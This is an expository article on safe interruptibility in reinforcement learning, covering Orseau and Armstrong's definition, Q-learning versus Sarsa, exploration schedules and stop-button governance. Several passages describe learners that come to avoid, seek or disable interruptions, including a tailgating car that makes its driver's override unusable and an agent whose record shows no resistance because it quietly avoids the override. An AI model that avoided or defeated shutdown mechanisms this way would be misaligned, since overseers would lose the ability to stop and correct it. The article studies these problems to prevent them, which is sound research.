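# Safe interruptibility theorems for off-policy and on-policy reinforcement learners

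## Why interruptions can distort what a reinforcement learner learns

Reinforcement learners are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. People who train such a program, or the robot it controls, sometimes have to override it temporarily to stop it from damaging something, get it out of a delicate situation, or use it for a job it never learned. A learner is safely interruptible if these overrides have no lasting effect on what it learns. After enough training, such a learner chooses as well as it would if nobody were ever going to override it again.

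Safe interruptibility dates from 2016, when Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong formally defined it in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning rule from 1989, is safely interruptible without modification, and that the closely related rule Sarsa is not, but becomes so with a small change. The two rules differ in a single term, and much of the theory depends on that term.

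### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position and battery charge, and takes an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state. Designers use the reward to specify the task. For example, a robot that collects empty cans might receive a reward of 1 for each can and -3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it.

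What counts is the sum of rewards over time, so an action that pays nothing now may still be the best one if it leads somewhere profitable. A task may also run forever, and then a plain sum could grow without limit. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. From time t onwards the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

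With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare actions, many learners estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards, so the same action in the same state can have different Q-values under different policies. For example, going out to fetch a parcel has a high Q-value if the robot will then pick the parcel up, but a low one if it will turn round at the door.

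Most of the proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. This is really a demand on how the designers describe the state, which has to contain everything about the past that still makes a difference. The assumption pays for itself by letting Q-values refer to one another across a single step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, then for a policy π

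Q^π(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ·Q^π(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π.

For the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected discounted reward from every state, the next action is simply the best one available:

Q\*(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ·max_b Q\*(s′, b).

An agent that knew Q\* could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value in its current state, which is called acting greedily. A learning agent has only estimates of Q\*, and if it always acted greedily on them, it might never retry an action that had one unlucky early result. So it also explores, commonly with an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise.

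### Two update rules, one term apart

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table with one estimate for each state-action pair. After every step, they adjust only the entry for the action just taken, moving it part of the way towards a new target. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves.

| Learner | New value of Q(s, a) after receiving r and reaching s′ |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·**max_b Q(s′, b)**] |
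| Sarsa | (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·**Q(s′, a′)**], where a′ is the action the agent takes next |

Only the terms in bold differ. Both estimate future reward from the next state, s′, onward. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any action available in s′, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next. Sarsa is named for the five items it uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

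Q-learning and Sarsa can move the same estimate in opposite directions after the same experience. For example, suppose Q(s, a) = 5, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The agent takes action a, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state with two actions, whose estimated values are 10 and 2. Because it is exploring, it chooses the action with the lower estimate. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so it raises Q(s, a) to 5.5. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it lowers Q(s, a) to 4.78.

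Q-learning and Sarsa are both correct, but they estimate different things. Q-learning is an off-policy learner because it estimates the value of the greedy policy while a different, more random policy generates its data. Sarsa is an on-policy learner because it estimates the value of the policy it is following, including the random moves.

In a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. One move in ten is random. Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so a random move occasionally sends the agent over. Sarsa learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training because the agent falls less often. If the designers gradually eliminate the random moves, the detour no longer helps, and both learners end up taking the route along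 the edge.

An interruption resembles a random exploratory move because something other than the agent's learned policy picks the action. Designers can phase out exploration as training goes on, but they want interruptions to keep working and become more reliable.

### How an override becomes part of the task

Orseau and Armstrong introduce the problem with a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the designers reward it more. But it rains about half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a human has to shut it down and bring it indoors. Half of the outdoor trips therefore fail, and over time the robot shifts towards sorting.

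Suppose that a ruined trip takes as long as a successful one and yields no reward. Rain then halves the average reward for carrying. If sorting yields less than carrying does without rescues, but more than half as much, the rescues make sorting the more rewarding job. The robot can learn this just by averaging its rewards, without any concept of a human or an off switch. Its conclusion is correct for the task it has experienced, which includes the rescues, but nobody meant the rescues to be part of the task.

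This distortion comes entirely from people interrupting the learner, and it would occur even if every interruption were wise. It is a separate problem from a badly chosen reward, which Orseau and Armstrong illustrate with a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. In their warehouse example, they assume that the operator has chosen the right reward.

Interruptions can also bias a learner toward seeking them. If the humans set the rescued robot down beside the sorting bench, saving it a slow drive back, the robot might learn to go out into the rain to get there faster. A satisfactory theory has to rule out learning to seek interruptions as well as learning to avoid them.

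The warehouse robot only drifts away from the work its designers wanted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes a more serious case. Two self-driving cars travel along a narrow road, rewarded for speed and penalised for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He does not brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car can therefore earn more reward by tailgating, since the penalty for closeness is smaller than the loss from Adam's braking. Adam's controls still work, but when snow falls and he needs to slow down, he is afraid to use them. The example involves two learners, and El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the single-agent theory does not carry over to it unchanged, but it shows how an ordinary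 reward that does not refer to brakes or overrides can teach a machine to make an override unusable.

Orseau and Armstrong instead want an agent to act as if it will never be interrupted again, however often it has been interrupted before. For example, engineers might train a rover on Earth for use on Mars, stopping it and putting it back at the start each time it strays out of bounds. Nobody will do that on Mars, so an assumption that may seem false during training will be true there, and habits that depend on being rescued would be harmful.

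### The kill switch, and what came before it

Installing a kill switch poses no technical challenge, but training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch does. Journalists took the 2016 paper to be about the switch itself. Its abstract mentions a "big red button", and the phrase spread. Motherboard's *Google Researchers Have Come Up With an AI Kill Switch* defined a safely interruptible AI as "one that can always be shut down, no matter what". El Mhamdi and colleagues rightly call this sort of description misleading. The word "always" is also wrong, since the proofs allow some interruptions to fail during training so that the agent can keep exploring.

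The paper had two forerunners. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described an agent that gains nothing by blocking or encouraging a change to its values. The 2016 paper credits Armstrong's 2015 work with the idea of "compensatory rewards", which offset the bias that a single interruption would cause. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied agents that tolerate or assist correction by their programmers, and showed that such rewards are hard to set correctly. An agent rewarded too little for shutting down has an incentive to keep people from pressing the shutdown button, while an agent rewarded too much has an incentive to get it pressed.

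The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which contributed to both lines of work, contrasted them when it announced the new paper in June 2016. The corrigibility paper looked for agents that are indifferent to changes in their goals, while *Safely Interruptible Agents* looks for agents that are indifferent to changes in their policies, meaning interventions in their day-to-day behavior. The second aim is narrower and allows a different method. The reward stays as it is, so nobody has to calculate an extra reward that exactly offsets the loss from an interruption. The method depends instead on whether the learning rule lets interruptions affect what the agent learns.

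### Putting the interruption in the policy

Orseau and Armstrong first change where the interruption happens. In the warehouse example, it happens in the environment. When the robot tries to carry a box, the environment shuts it down half of the time. Any learner that estimates the value of carrying will average in those shutdowns, because in its data they are one of the outcomes of carrying.

Suppose instead that the rain triggers a signal inside the robot that overrides its choice of action, so that it drives itself indoors when it would have carried a box. It then looks as if the robot had "decided" to follow a different policy for a while. Orseau and Armstrong call this temporary policy the interruption policy, and they call the robot's usual policy the base policy. The environment has not changed, since carrying a box and driving indoors each lead to the same results as before.

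Q-learning and Sarsa both update the table entry for the action that the agent executed. On a rainy trip that action is driving indoors, so the result goes into that entry, and the entry for carrying boxes records only what happened when the robot really carried boxes. Interruptions affect which experiences the robot collects and how often, but they no longer cause it to credit results to the wrong action.

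This advantage depends on how the designers build the override. It has to work through the robot's own controls and consist of actions that the robot could have taken by itself. A person who picks the robot up and carries it away has still intervened in the environment, regardless of how the intervention is described in theory.

Even then, Orseau and Armstrong say the move solves only half of the problem. Interruptions no longer distort the learned value of carrying boxes, but the robot first has to go outside, and the value of going outside depends on what the update assumes will happen next. Q-learning assumes the robot will take the best available action, which is to carry a box, while Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions still affect its value for going outside.

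## The formal definition of safe interruptibility

If an interruption is treated as a change of policy, a single formula can describe how an interrupted agent behaves. Orseau and Armstrong start from that formula. They then have to decide which policy the agent should end up with, and how to measure its distance from that policy when interruptions have affected all its experience.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a policy so that it can depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, not only on its current state. A learning algorithm then counts as a single policy. Q-learning, for example, computes a table of estimates from the history, and the table determines the probability of each next action. A definition for policies therefore covers learners too, and the base policy is usually a program that is still learning.

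### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme consists of an initiation function I, a sequence of probabilities θ_t, and an interruption policy π^INT, all of which the designers specify.

The initiation function takes the history so far and returns a number from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the situation definitely calls for an interruption, for example because the robot's sensors recognise the edge of a cliff or an operator has sent a stop signal by remote control. The designers decide which signals count, so that not just anyone can stop the robot at any time. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a simpler version that returns 1 if the agent observes that someone has pushed the stop button and 0 otherwise.

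The interruption policy might make the robot step back from the cliff or stop moving at once.

The number θ_t, also between 0 and 1, is the probability that a requested interruption takes effect at time t, so the agent switches to the interruption policy with probability θ_t·I. Without θ_t, an agent that is always interrupted in a certain state might never try its own actions there, and so might never learn which is best. The designers therefore let some interruptions fail early in training, then raise θ_t towards 1 at a pace that depends on how much the learner has to explore.

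Both I and θ_t belong to the agent and determine how its control software responds to a button press. The press itself happens in the environment and reaches the agent as part of its history. Orseau and Armstrong explicitly state that θ_t does not measure how often people press the button. An operator can press it once a year or once a minute without changing θ_t. The definition relies on the designers being free to choose θ_t, which they can do because it is a setting inside the agent.

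The software makes a new random draw at every time step. Suppose the warehouse robot needs ten steps to drive indoors and θ_t = 0.9 throughout. The override holds for all ten steps with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Otherwise the base policy regains control for at least one step. The scheme has no separate rule for ending an interruption, which lasts as long as I triggers it and the draws succeed. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to simulated drones and adds such a rule, a termination function that gives the probability of handing back control after a given number of steps. It also sets θ_t = 1, assuming that every override works once a drone is in service.

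The interruption operator, INT^θ, combines the three parts. It turns a base policy π into an interruptible policy INT^θ(π), which takes action a after history h with probability

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t·I(h)·π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t·I(h))·π(a | h).

For example, suppose it is raining, so I = 1, and θ_t = 0.9. Under the base policy, the robot would carry a box with probability 0.95 and drive indoors with probability 0.05. Under the interruption policy, it would always drive indoors. The robot then carries a box with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and drives indoors with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905. If θ_t = 0, the formula reduces to the base policy.

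As El Mhamdi and colleagues observe, the operator works on any policy whatever, but it may change what the agent learns.

### The optimal policy and the int-optimal policy

Write V(π) for the expected discounted reward from following π. Two policies could serve as the target for learning:

- the optimal policy π\*, which maximises V(π);
- the int-optimal policy π\*_θ, which maximises V(INT^θ(π)).

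Of all base policies, the optimal policy yields the most reward if no interruption ever happens again, while the int-optimal policy yields the most when future interruptions are taken into account.

Orseau and Armstrong choose the optimal policy as the target, rather than the int-optimal policy, because planning for interruptions leads the warehouse robot to stop carrying boxes. They concede that converging to the int-optimal policy seems desirable, since an agent that faces more interruptions will collect more reward if it plans for them. An agent that follows the optimal policy may therefore collect less reward while interruptions continue.

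An interruption in this framework can never raise the agent's reward above what π\* would earn. INT^θ(π) is a policy made up of actions the agent could have chosen, so its value cannot exceed V(π\*). This rules out the lift to the sorting bench, since the robot now has to drive there itself.

### Two policies on one history

To compare a learner with π\*, Orseau and Armstrong define the extension value. For two policies π and π′,

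V_t(π, π′) is the expected discounted reward from time t onwards if π chose every action before t and π′ chooses every action from t on.

The extension value compares the interrupted learner's policy with the ideal policy by starting both from the same place, with the same past. It gives the reward that the ideal policy would collect if it took charge of the interrupted robot where it now stands. A more obvious method would be to run the interrupted learner and an ideal, uninterrupted agent separately from the beginning and compare their rewards, but that comparison would be affected by where the interruptions had left the learner. On a wet afternoon, the interrupted robot is indoors while the ideal robot is outside picking up a box, so the ideal robot will collect more reward over the next few minutes even if both would now make the same choices in the same situation.

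Starting from a shared history also deals with irreversible mistakes. In a general environment, a learner may do permanent damage while exploring. If it were compared with a flawless agent that had its own history, one early accident could prevent the learner from ever matching that agent, however well it chose afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong took their solution from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which evaluates the optimal policy on the learner's own history.

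Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge the drawback that a learner counts as optimal if it enters what they call a "hell" state, an extremely bad state from which it can never escape. The optimal policy could do no better from there, so the gap between the two is zero. With interruptions, the interruption policy could take the agent into such a state. If an override drove a robot into a pit, for example, none of the robot's later choices would matter, so there would be no gap. The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa exclude such traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other.

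### Optimal in the limit

A learner starts out knowing nothing, so it cannot match π\* immediately. The most it can do is close the gap over time. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

V_t(π, π\*) − V_t(π, π) tends to 0 as t grows.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap tends to 0:

(1/t) · the sum over k = 1, …, t of [V_k(π, π\*) − V_k(π, π)] tends to 0.

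In both cases this has to hold in every environment in some specified class, such as all finite Markov decision processes.

Every strongly optimal policy is also weakly optimal, but a learner that keeps making occasional mistakes can be weakly optimal without being strongly optimal. Suppose the gap is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. The gap never settles at 0, so the learner is not strongly optimal. But only 11 of the first 1,024 steps have a gap, which makes the average about 0.01, and the learner is weakly optimal because this average tends to 0. Lattimore and Hutter introduced the weak condition for agents that can never safely stop exploring. It allows such an agent to make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the share of its time they take up tends to 0.

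In these formulas the policy that produces the history is also the one under evaluation. An interrupted agent separates the two roles, because the interruptible policy produces the history while the designers want to evaluate the base policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore define an asymptotically optimal extension. A policy π̂ is an extension of this kind for π if, on the histories that π produces,

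V_t(π, π\*) − V_t(π, π̂) tends to 0,

either at each step (strong) or on average (weak). They expect the notion to be useful mainly when the two policies share information. A base policy shares a great deal with its interruptible version, since it reads the same table of estimates, and interrupted experience has filled that table.

### Definition 6

With these parts in place, Definition 6 of the 2016 paper is short. A base policy π is safely interruptible if

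for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π^INT, there exists a sequence θ_t tending to 1 such that π is an asymptotically optimal extension of INT^θ(π).

Written out for the strong version, the requirement is that

V_t(INT^θ(π), π\*) − V_t(INT^θ(π), π) tends to 0 with probability 1.

The definition uses a hypothetical in which the agent runs under interruptions until time t, when the override is permanently disconnected and either the base policy or the optimal policy takes over. The base policy is safely interruptible if the choice between them makes less and less difference as t grows. The disconnection is only a way of measuring what the agent has learned. In practice, the interruptions continue and become more reliable.

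The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters. The initiation function and the interruption policy come first, and the definition puts no limits on them, so the base policy has to cope with an operator who interrupts at the worst moments and makes the agent do foolish things. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe safely interruptible agents as able to learn "despite being constantly interrupted in the worst possible manner". The designers choose θ_t after the initiation function and interruption policy are fixed, so they may adapt it to those two but not to the environment, because the same sequence has to work for every environment in the class.

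The definition requires success for at least one sequence θ_t that tends to 1. Requiring it for every such sequence would be too strict, because one of them is θ_t = 1 from the start. If I is also 1 everywhere, the interruption policy then chooses every action, and in general no learner could work out the best action from the results of those actions alone. The definition still requires θ_t to tend to 1 because otherwise the designers could set θ_t = 0, never interrupt the agent, and declare it safely interruptible.

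The word "safely" refers to the effect on learning. The interruption policy can be anything, including something dangerous. A robot whose override steers it into traffic may still satisfy Definition 6, so designers still have to make sure the override itself is a good one.

### The optimal policy qualifies

Theorem 7 establishes that the optimal policy π\* is safely interruptible in its own environment, in the strong sense. The proof takes one line. Substituting π\* for the base policy turns the gap into

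V_t(INT^θ(π\*), π\*) − V_t(INT^θ(π\*), π\*) = 0.

The two terms are identical, so the gap is zero at every step, for every interruption scheme and every θ_t.

The theorem is almost a tautology, but it gives designers a method. They can train an agent without interruptions until it has found π\*, then apply the interruption operator to the finished policy. Orseau and Armstrong point out that this avoids the real difficulty, which arises when people have to interrupt an agent that is still learning in a changing environment.

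### The int-optimal policy does not

By Theorem 8, the int-optimal policy is not safely interruptible in general, even in the weak sense. One counterexample is enough to prove this. Orseau and Armstrong use a Markov decision process with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5, in which the agent starts in s1. Let both actions in s2 lead back to s1:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
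| s1 | a | 1 | s2 |
| s1 | b | 0.9 | s1 |
| s2 | a | 1 | s1 |
| s2 | b | 0 | s1 |

The initiation function is 1 in s2 and 0 in s1, and the interruption policy always takes b. An interruption therefore reduces the agent's reward by one unit, and the agent can avoid all interruptions by staying in s1.

Without interruptions, an agent that always takes action a receives a reward of 1 every step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. An agent that always takes action b in s1 receives 0.9 every step, for a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The optimal policy therefore takes a and visits s2 every other step.

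Now let interruptions in s2 take effect with a fixed probability θ. For an agent whose base policy always takes a, let x be the value of being in s1 and y the value of being in s2. Then

x = 1 + 0.5y and y = (1 − θ) + 0.5x,

and solving the pair gives x = 2 − 2θ/3. An agent that stays in s1 still gets 1.8, whatever θ is. Staying becomes the better choice when 2 − 2θ/3 is less than 1.8, which happens once θ exceeds 0.3.

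Definition 6 requires θ_t to tend to 1, so it eventually stays above 0.3. From then on, the int-optimal policy takes b whenever the agent is in s1, and the agent never leaves. If the override were disconnected at any later time, the optimal policy would earn 2 from s1, while the int-optimal policy would still earn 1.8. The gap is 0.2 at every step, so the average gap also tends to 0.2. No choice of θ_t changes this, so the int-optimal policy fails both versions of the definition.

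Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses an upper bound instead of solving for x. They take θ_t to be at least 0.5, subtract the expected loss from the first visit to s2, and assume a reward of 1 at every later step. This gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, which is less than 1.8. The bound holds wherever the actions in s2 lead, because no reward exceeds 1. It is loose because it leaves out every interruption after the first. The exact value at θ = 0.5 is about 1.67, and the agent would switch to b at a much lower θ.

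The int-optimal agent in this example stays in s1, earns nine tenths of the maximum reward, and never triggers the override. An operator who checked its record for signs of resistance would find no interruptions.

The optimal policy keeps going to s2. With θ close to 1, it loses a reward on almost every visit and earns about 1.33, roughly a quarter less than the int-optimal policy's 1.8. Designers who want safe interruptibility have to accept this loss for as long as the interruptions continue. With the same two states, Q-learning ends up taking a, while Sarsa ends up taking b.

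### What can happen before the limit

Definition 6 restricts only what happens in the limit. In the two-state example, a base policy that took b for its first billion steps and a forever afterwards would be safely interruptible in the strong sense. The definition doesn't require the gap to close at any particular rate, and the weak version allows the agent to return to avoiding s2 infinitely often, as long as it does so more and more rarely. An operator who wants to know how a robot will behave this month needs further evidence, such as a rate of convergence or test results.

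El Mhamdi and colleagues instead propose a condition that applies at every step. Their "dynamic safe interruptibility" requires that, given the current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update be the same for every θ. It also requires that the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often under some θ_t that tends to 1. They designed it for several agents learning together, a setting where many algorithms are not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, so Definition 6 is of little use. They acknowledge that, even under their condition, interruptions can make some entries in the table change more often than others. If learning could converge to several points, this may bias it towards one of them.

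Definition 6 also compares rewards rather than actions. If two courses of action earn the same reward, an optimal policy may follow either, and one of them might happen to break the stop button. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted gains nothing by disabling the button or by keeping it working.

Experiments by Conrad and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong after a finite amount of training. Their simulated drone has to reach a destination without hitting other aircraft. Because it sees the traffic only partially, it relies on a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. During an override, the network keeps updating this memory, but the observations now come from manoeuvres that someone else has chosen. To measure the effect, Conrad and colleagues ran pairs of flights with the same starting conditions and random seed, one with an override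 and one without.

Interruptions made it harder to recover information about the task from the network's memory, and raised the risk of a collision after the drone regained control. This happened even though the network had been trained with interruptions, under a rule that assigned no direct credit or blame to proposed actions that the drone had not carried out. Three redesigned networks, which received a signal when an override had taken place, retained more of the information. The best of them had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard network. A policy that satisfied the strong version of Definition 6 would eventually choose well after regaining control too, since the definition covers all the histories that the interrupted agent produces. But the definition guarantees nothing about a network that has stopped learning and is already flying.

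### The wider sense of interruptibility

People who write about the governance of AI agents now often use "interruptibility" more broadly, to mean that operators can pause, redirect or stop a running agent at any time and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanism. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for standard mechanisms for authorised overseers to stop a single action or a whole agent, and for ways to track work the agent has delegated and resume it safely if the interruption proves unnecessary. It cites Orseau and Armstrong for this requirement, although their definition deals with a different problem.

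The wider sense also appears in law. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a button is only a small part of what is needed. Someone must have the authority to use it, and rules must establish what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts. Perez also stresses that a capable agent may model the mechanism and act to defeat it. Perez cites the 2016 paper for its actual subject, the effect of interruptions on learning.

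Orseau and Armstrong's framework assumes part of what the wider sense demands. The operator INT^θ applies to whatever base policy the agent has, and the agent cannot act to rewrite I or lower θ_t. It can only influence its history, for instance by blocking the stop signal before it arrives. Safe interruptibility is meant to keep training from giving the agent a reason to do that. In 2016, MIRI described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility.

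An agent can have either property without the other. The warehouse robot could have a stop button it cannot disable and still learn to stay indoors, where nobody needs to press it. If someone unplugs a Q-learner's stop button, nobody can stop the agent, but its learning rule still satisfies Definition 6 under the same conditions as before.

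## How much exploration the proofs need, and how often an interruption must fail

Most of those conditions are about exploration. Q-learning's estimates reach the correct values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and each interruption can prevent it from trying an action.

Suppose the warehouse robot's state includes the weather, and the designers set θ_t = 1 from the first step. Whenever the robot is outside in the rain, the override drives it indoors. The robot's table has an entry for carrying a box in the rain, but the robot never does this, so the entry keeps its initial value. If that value is too low, the base policy prefers driving indoors, and more training will not correct it because the robot never gets data about carrying. If someone then disconnected the override, the robot would still leave the boxes outside.

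An interruption that always works can also cut the agent off from everything beyond the place where it happens. In one of the test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent has to cross a particular cell to get to its goal, and an interruption there has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends. If the interruption always worked, an agent that left the interruption mechanism alone would never reach the goal.

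The failed interruptions that Orseau and Armstrong allow must therefore become rarer as θ_t rises to 1, but remain frequent enough that the agent keeps getting chances to explore.

### Greedy in the limit, with infinite exploration

Learners that nobody interrupts face a similar conflict. An agent has to explore forever to be sure of its estimates, but it has to stop exploring to act on them. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, described a class of policies that manage both, which they called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. A policy is GLIE if

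- it takes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and
- in the limit, it is greedy with respect to the current Q-values, with probability 1.

For example, an ε-greedy policy is GLIE if ε = c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent explores less each time it returns to a state, but it never stops exploring.

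In Orseau and Armstrong's version of GLIE for interrupted agents, an interruptible policy INT^θ(π) is int-GLIE if the base policy π is greedy in the limit and INT^θ(π) visits every state-action pair infinitely often. An agent with θ_t = 0 can also be int-GLIE, so their theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa separately require θ_t → 1.

Their Proposition 11 gives two schedules that meet all these requirements for an ε-greedy base policy. In both, c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and no greater than 1:

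- ε = c/√n(s) and θ = 1 − c′/√n(s);
- ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where log is the natural logarithm.

Neither schedule depends on I or on the interruption policy, so a designer can use the same one whatever the operator does.

### When a rare event keeps happening

Both proofs rest on the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which concerns infinite sequences of random events. If the probabilities of the events add up to a finite number, then with probability 1 only finitely many of them happen. If the probabilities add up to infinity and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen. An event can therefore become steadily less likely and still happen infinitely often, if its probability falls slowly enough.

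An agent's successive attempts at an action are not independent, because the result of one attempt changes the Q-values, which affect what the agent does on its next visit. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended version of the lemma that doesn't require independence. It uses the probability of each event given everything that happened before it.

### The schedule that counts visits

Let m be the number of actions, and consider the agent's nth visit to a state s. It can take a given action a in several ways, but for a lower bound one is enough. The agent is not interrupted, which has probability at least 1 − θ. The base policy explores, with probability ε, and its random choice falls on a, with probability 1/m. The probability of taking a is therefore at least

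(1/m) · (c/√n) · (c′/√n) = cc′/(m·n).

The sum of these bounds over all visits is a constant times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. By the extended lemma, the agent takes action a infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often.

It remains to show that the agent visits every state infinitely often. If it did not, it would visit some states infinitely often and others only finitely often. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so some action available in the first group of states must have a positive probability of leading to the second. The agent would take that action infinitely often and so reach the second group infinitely often, which is a contradiction. Every n(s) therefore tends to infinity, so ε tends to 0 and θ tends to 1, which completes the proof.

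The square roots are there because the two small probabilities multiply. If the designers kept ε = c/n, which is enough without interruptions, and let 1 − θ fall as 1/√n, the product would fall as 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum. An interruptible agent therefore has to explore more than an ordinary one. With two actions and ε = 1/√n, it would randomly try the non-greedy action about 1,000 times on average in the first million visits to a state where nobody interrupts it, compared with about 7 times under ε = 1/n.

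### The schedule that counts time steps

The logarithmic schedule needs a longer proof because ε and 1 − θ keep shrinking with time while the agent is away from a state. If the agent stays away long enough, both could become very small before it returns.

Let M be the diameter of the Markov decision process, so for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most M steps on average. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most M is 2M or more at most half the time, so that policy arrives in fewer than 2M steps with probability at least 1/2.

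The agent can follow the same route by luck. At each step, it does so if it is not interrupted, it explores, and its random action matches the route. One more piece of luck makes it take a given action when it arrives. Because ε and 1 − θ only fall, their values at the end of the trip give a lower bound for the whole trip. Starting from any state at time t, the probability of reaching a given state and taking a given action there within 2M + 1 steps is at least

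½ · [cc′ / (m · log²(t + 2M))]^(2M + 1).

This expression is a constant divided by the (4M + 2)th power of a logarithm. Any fixed power of log t grows more slowly than t, so the terms eventually exceed 1/t and their sum diverges. Applying the extended lemma to successive stretches of 2M + 1 steps then shows that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong's printed bound leaves out the probability that the random moves match the route, but this is only a constant factor, so the sum still diverges.

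"Eventually" can be a very long time. In a small grid with a diameter of 10 steps, the power is 42, and 1/(log t)^42 stays below 1/t until about step 10^99. The agent will normally explore much faster, since the bound counts only one lucky route and ignores all others. But nobody could use the proof to predict when training will be good enough.

### The schedules in numbers

Under the logarithmic schedule with c′ = 1, an interruption at step t fails with probability 1/log t. That is about 7.2% at step one million and 4.8% at step one billion. It does not drop to 1% until about step 10^43.

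These rates apply to single time steps. At step one million, the robot's ten-step drive indoors has only about a 47% chance of running without a break. But when an interruption fails, the base policy usually acts for only one step. The chance of two failures in a row is about 0.5%, so a robot that makes many decisions a second would normally stop with a barely noticeable delay.

Under the schedule that counts visits, the failure rate falls as the agent revisits a state. If c′ = 1, the rate is 100% on the first visit, 10% on the hundredth and 0.1% on the millionth. This is awkward for an operator, since an agent is most likely to need interrupting in an unfamiliar state.

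The table below compares the schedules in a difficult case, a state with two actions where I is always 1 and the interruption policy never picks the non-greedy action. The agent can then try that action only when an interruption fails. The last row shows what happens if the designers raise θ faster than Proposition 11 allows. The figures for the logarithmic schedule assume that the agent spends every time step in this state.

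| ε | 1 − θ | Failed interruptions in a million visits | Expected tries of the non-greedy action | Infinitely many tries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 1/√n | about 2,000 | about 7 | yes |
| 1/log t | 1/log t | about 79,000 | about 3,100 | yes |
| 1/√n | 1/n | about 14 | about 1.3 | no |

In the first row, nearly 300 interruptions fail for every try of the neglected action, because the base policy also explores less and less and usually takes the greedy action again when it gets control.

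The last row has far fewer failures, but the expected number of tries is only about 1.3 in total, however long training continues. If the action remains non-greedy, there is a 22% chance that the agent never tries it. An agent that does try it might do so only once, get an unlucky result, and never find out that the result was unusual.

Seven tries in a million visits is not many either. Both schedules make the agent increasingly slow to adapt to a changing environment. If the value of the neglected action changed after the millionth visit, the agent would need over six million more visits under the first schedule before it could expect to try that action once more. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in every policy whose exploration declines toward zero.

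### Is a stop button that sometimes fails safe?

One objection is that people want a stop button most when something has gone wrong, so one that works 93% of the time is a poor safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to stop an agent "at any point", using mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning. An override with θ_t below 1 does not meet that standard.

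El Mhamdi and colleagues concede that the schedules are very slow. They argue that the schedules have to ensure infinite exploration even if the operator tries to interrupt at every step. Because this should not happen in practice, they add, designers may be able to use a faster schedule.

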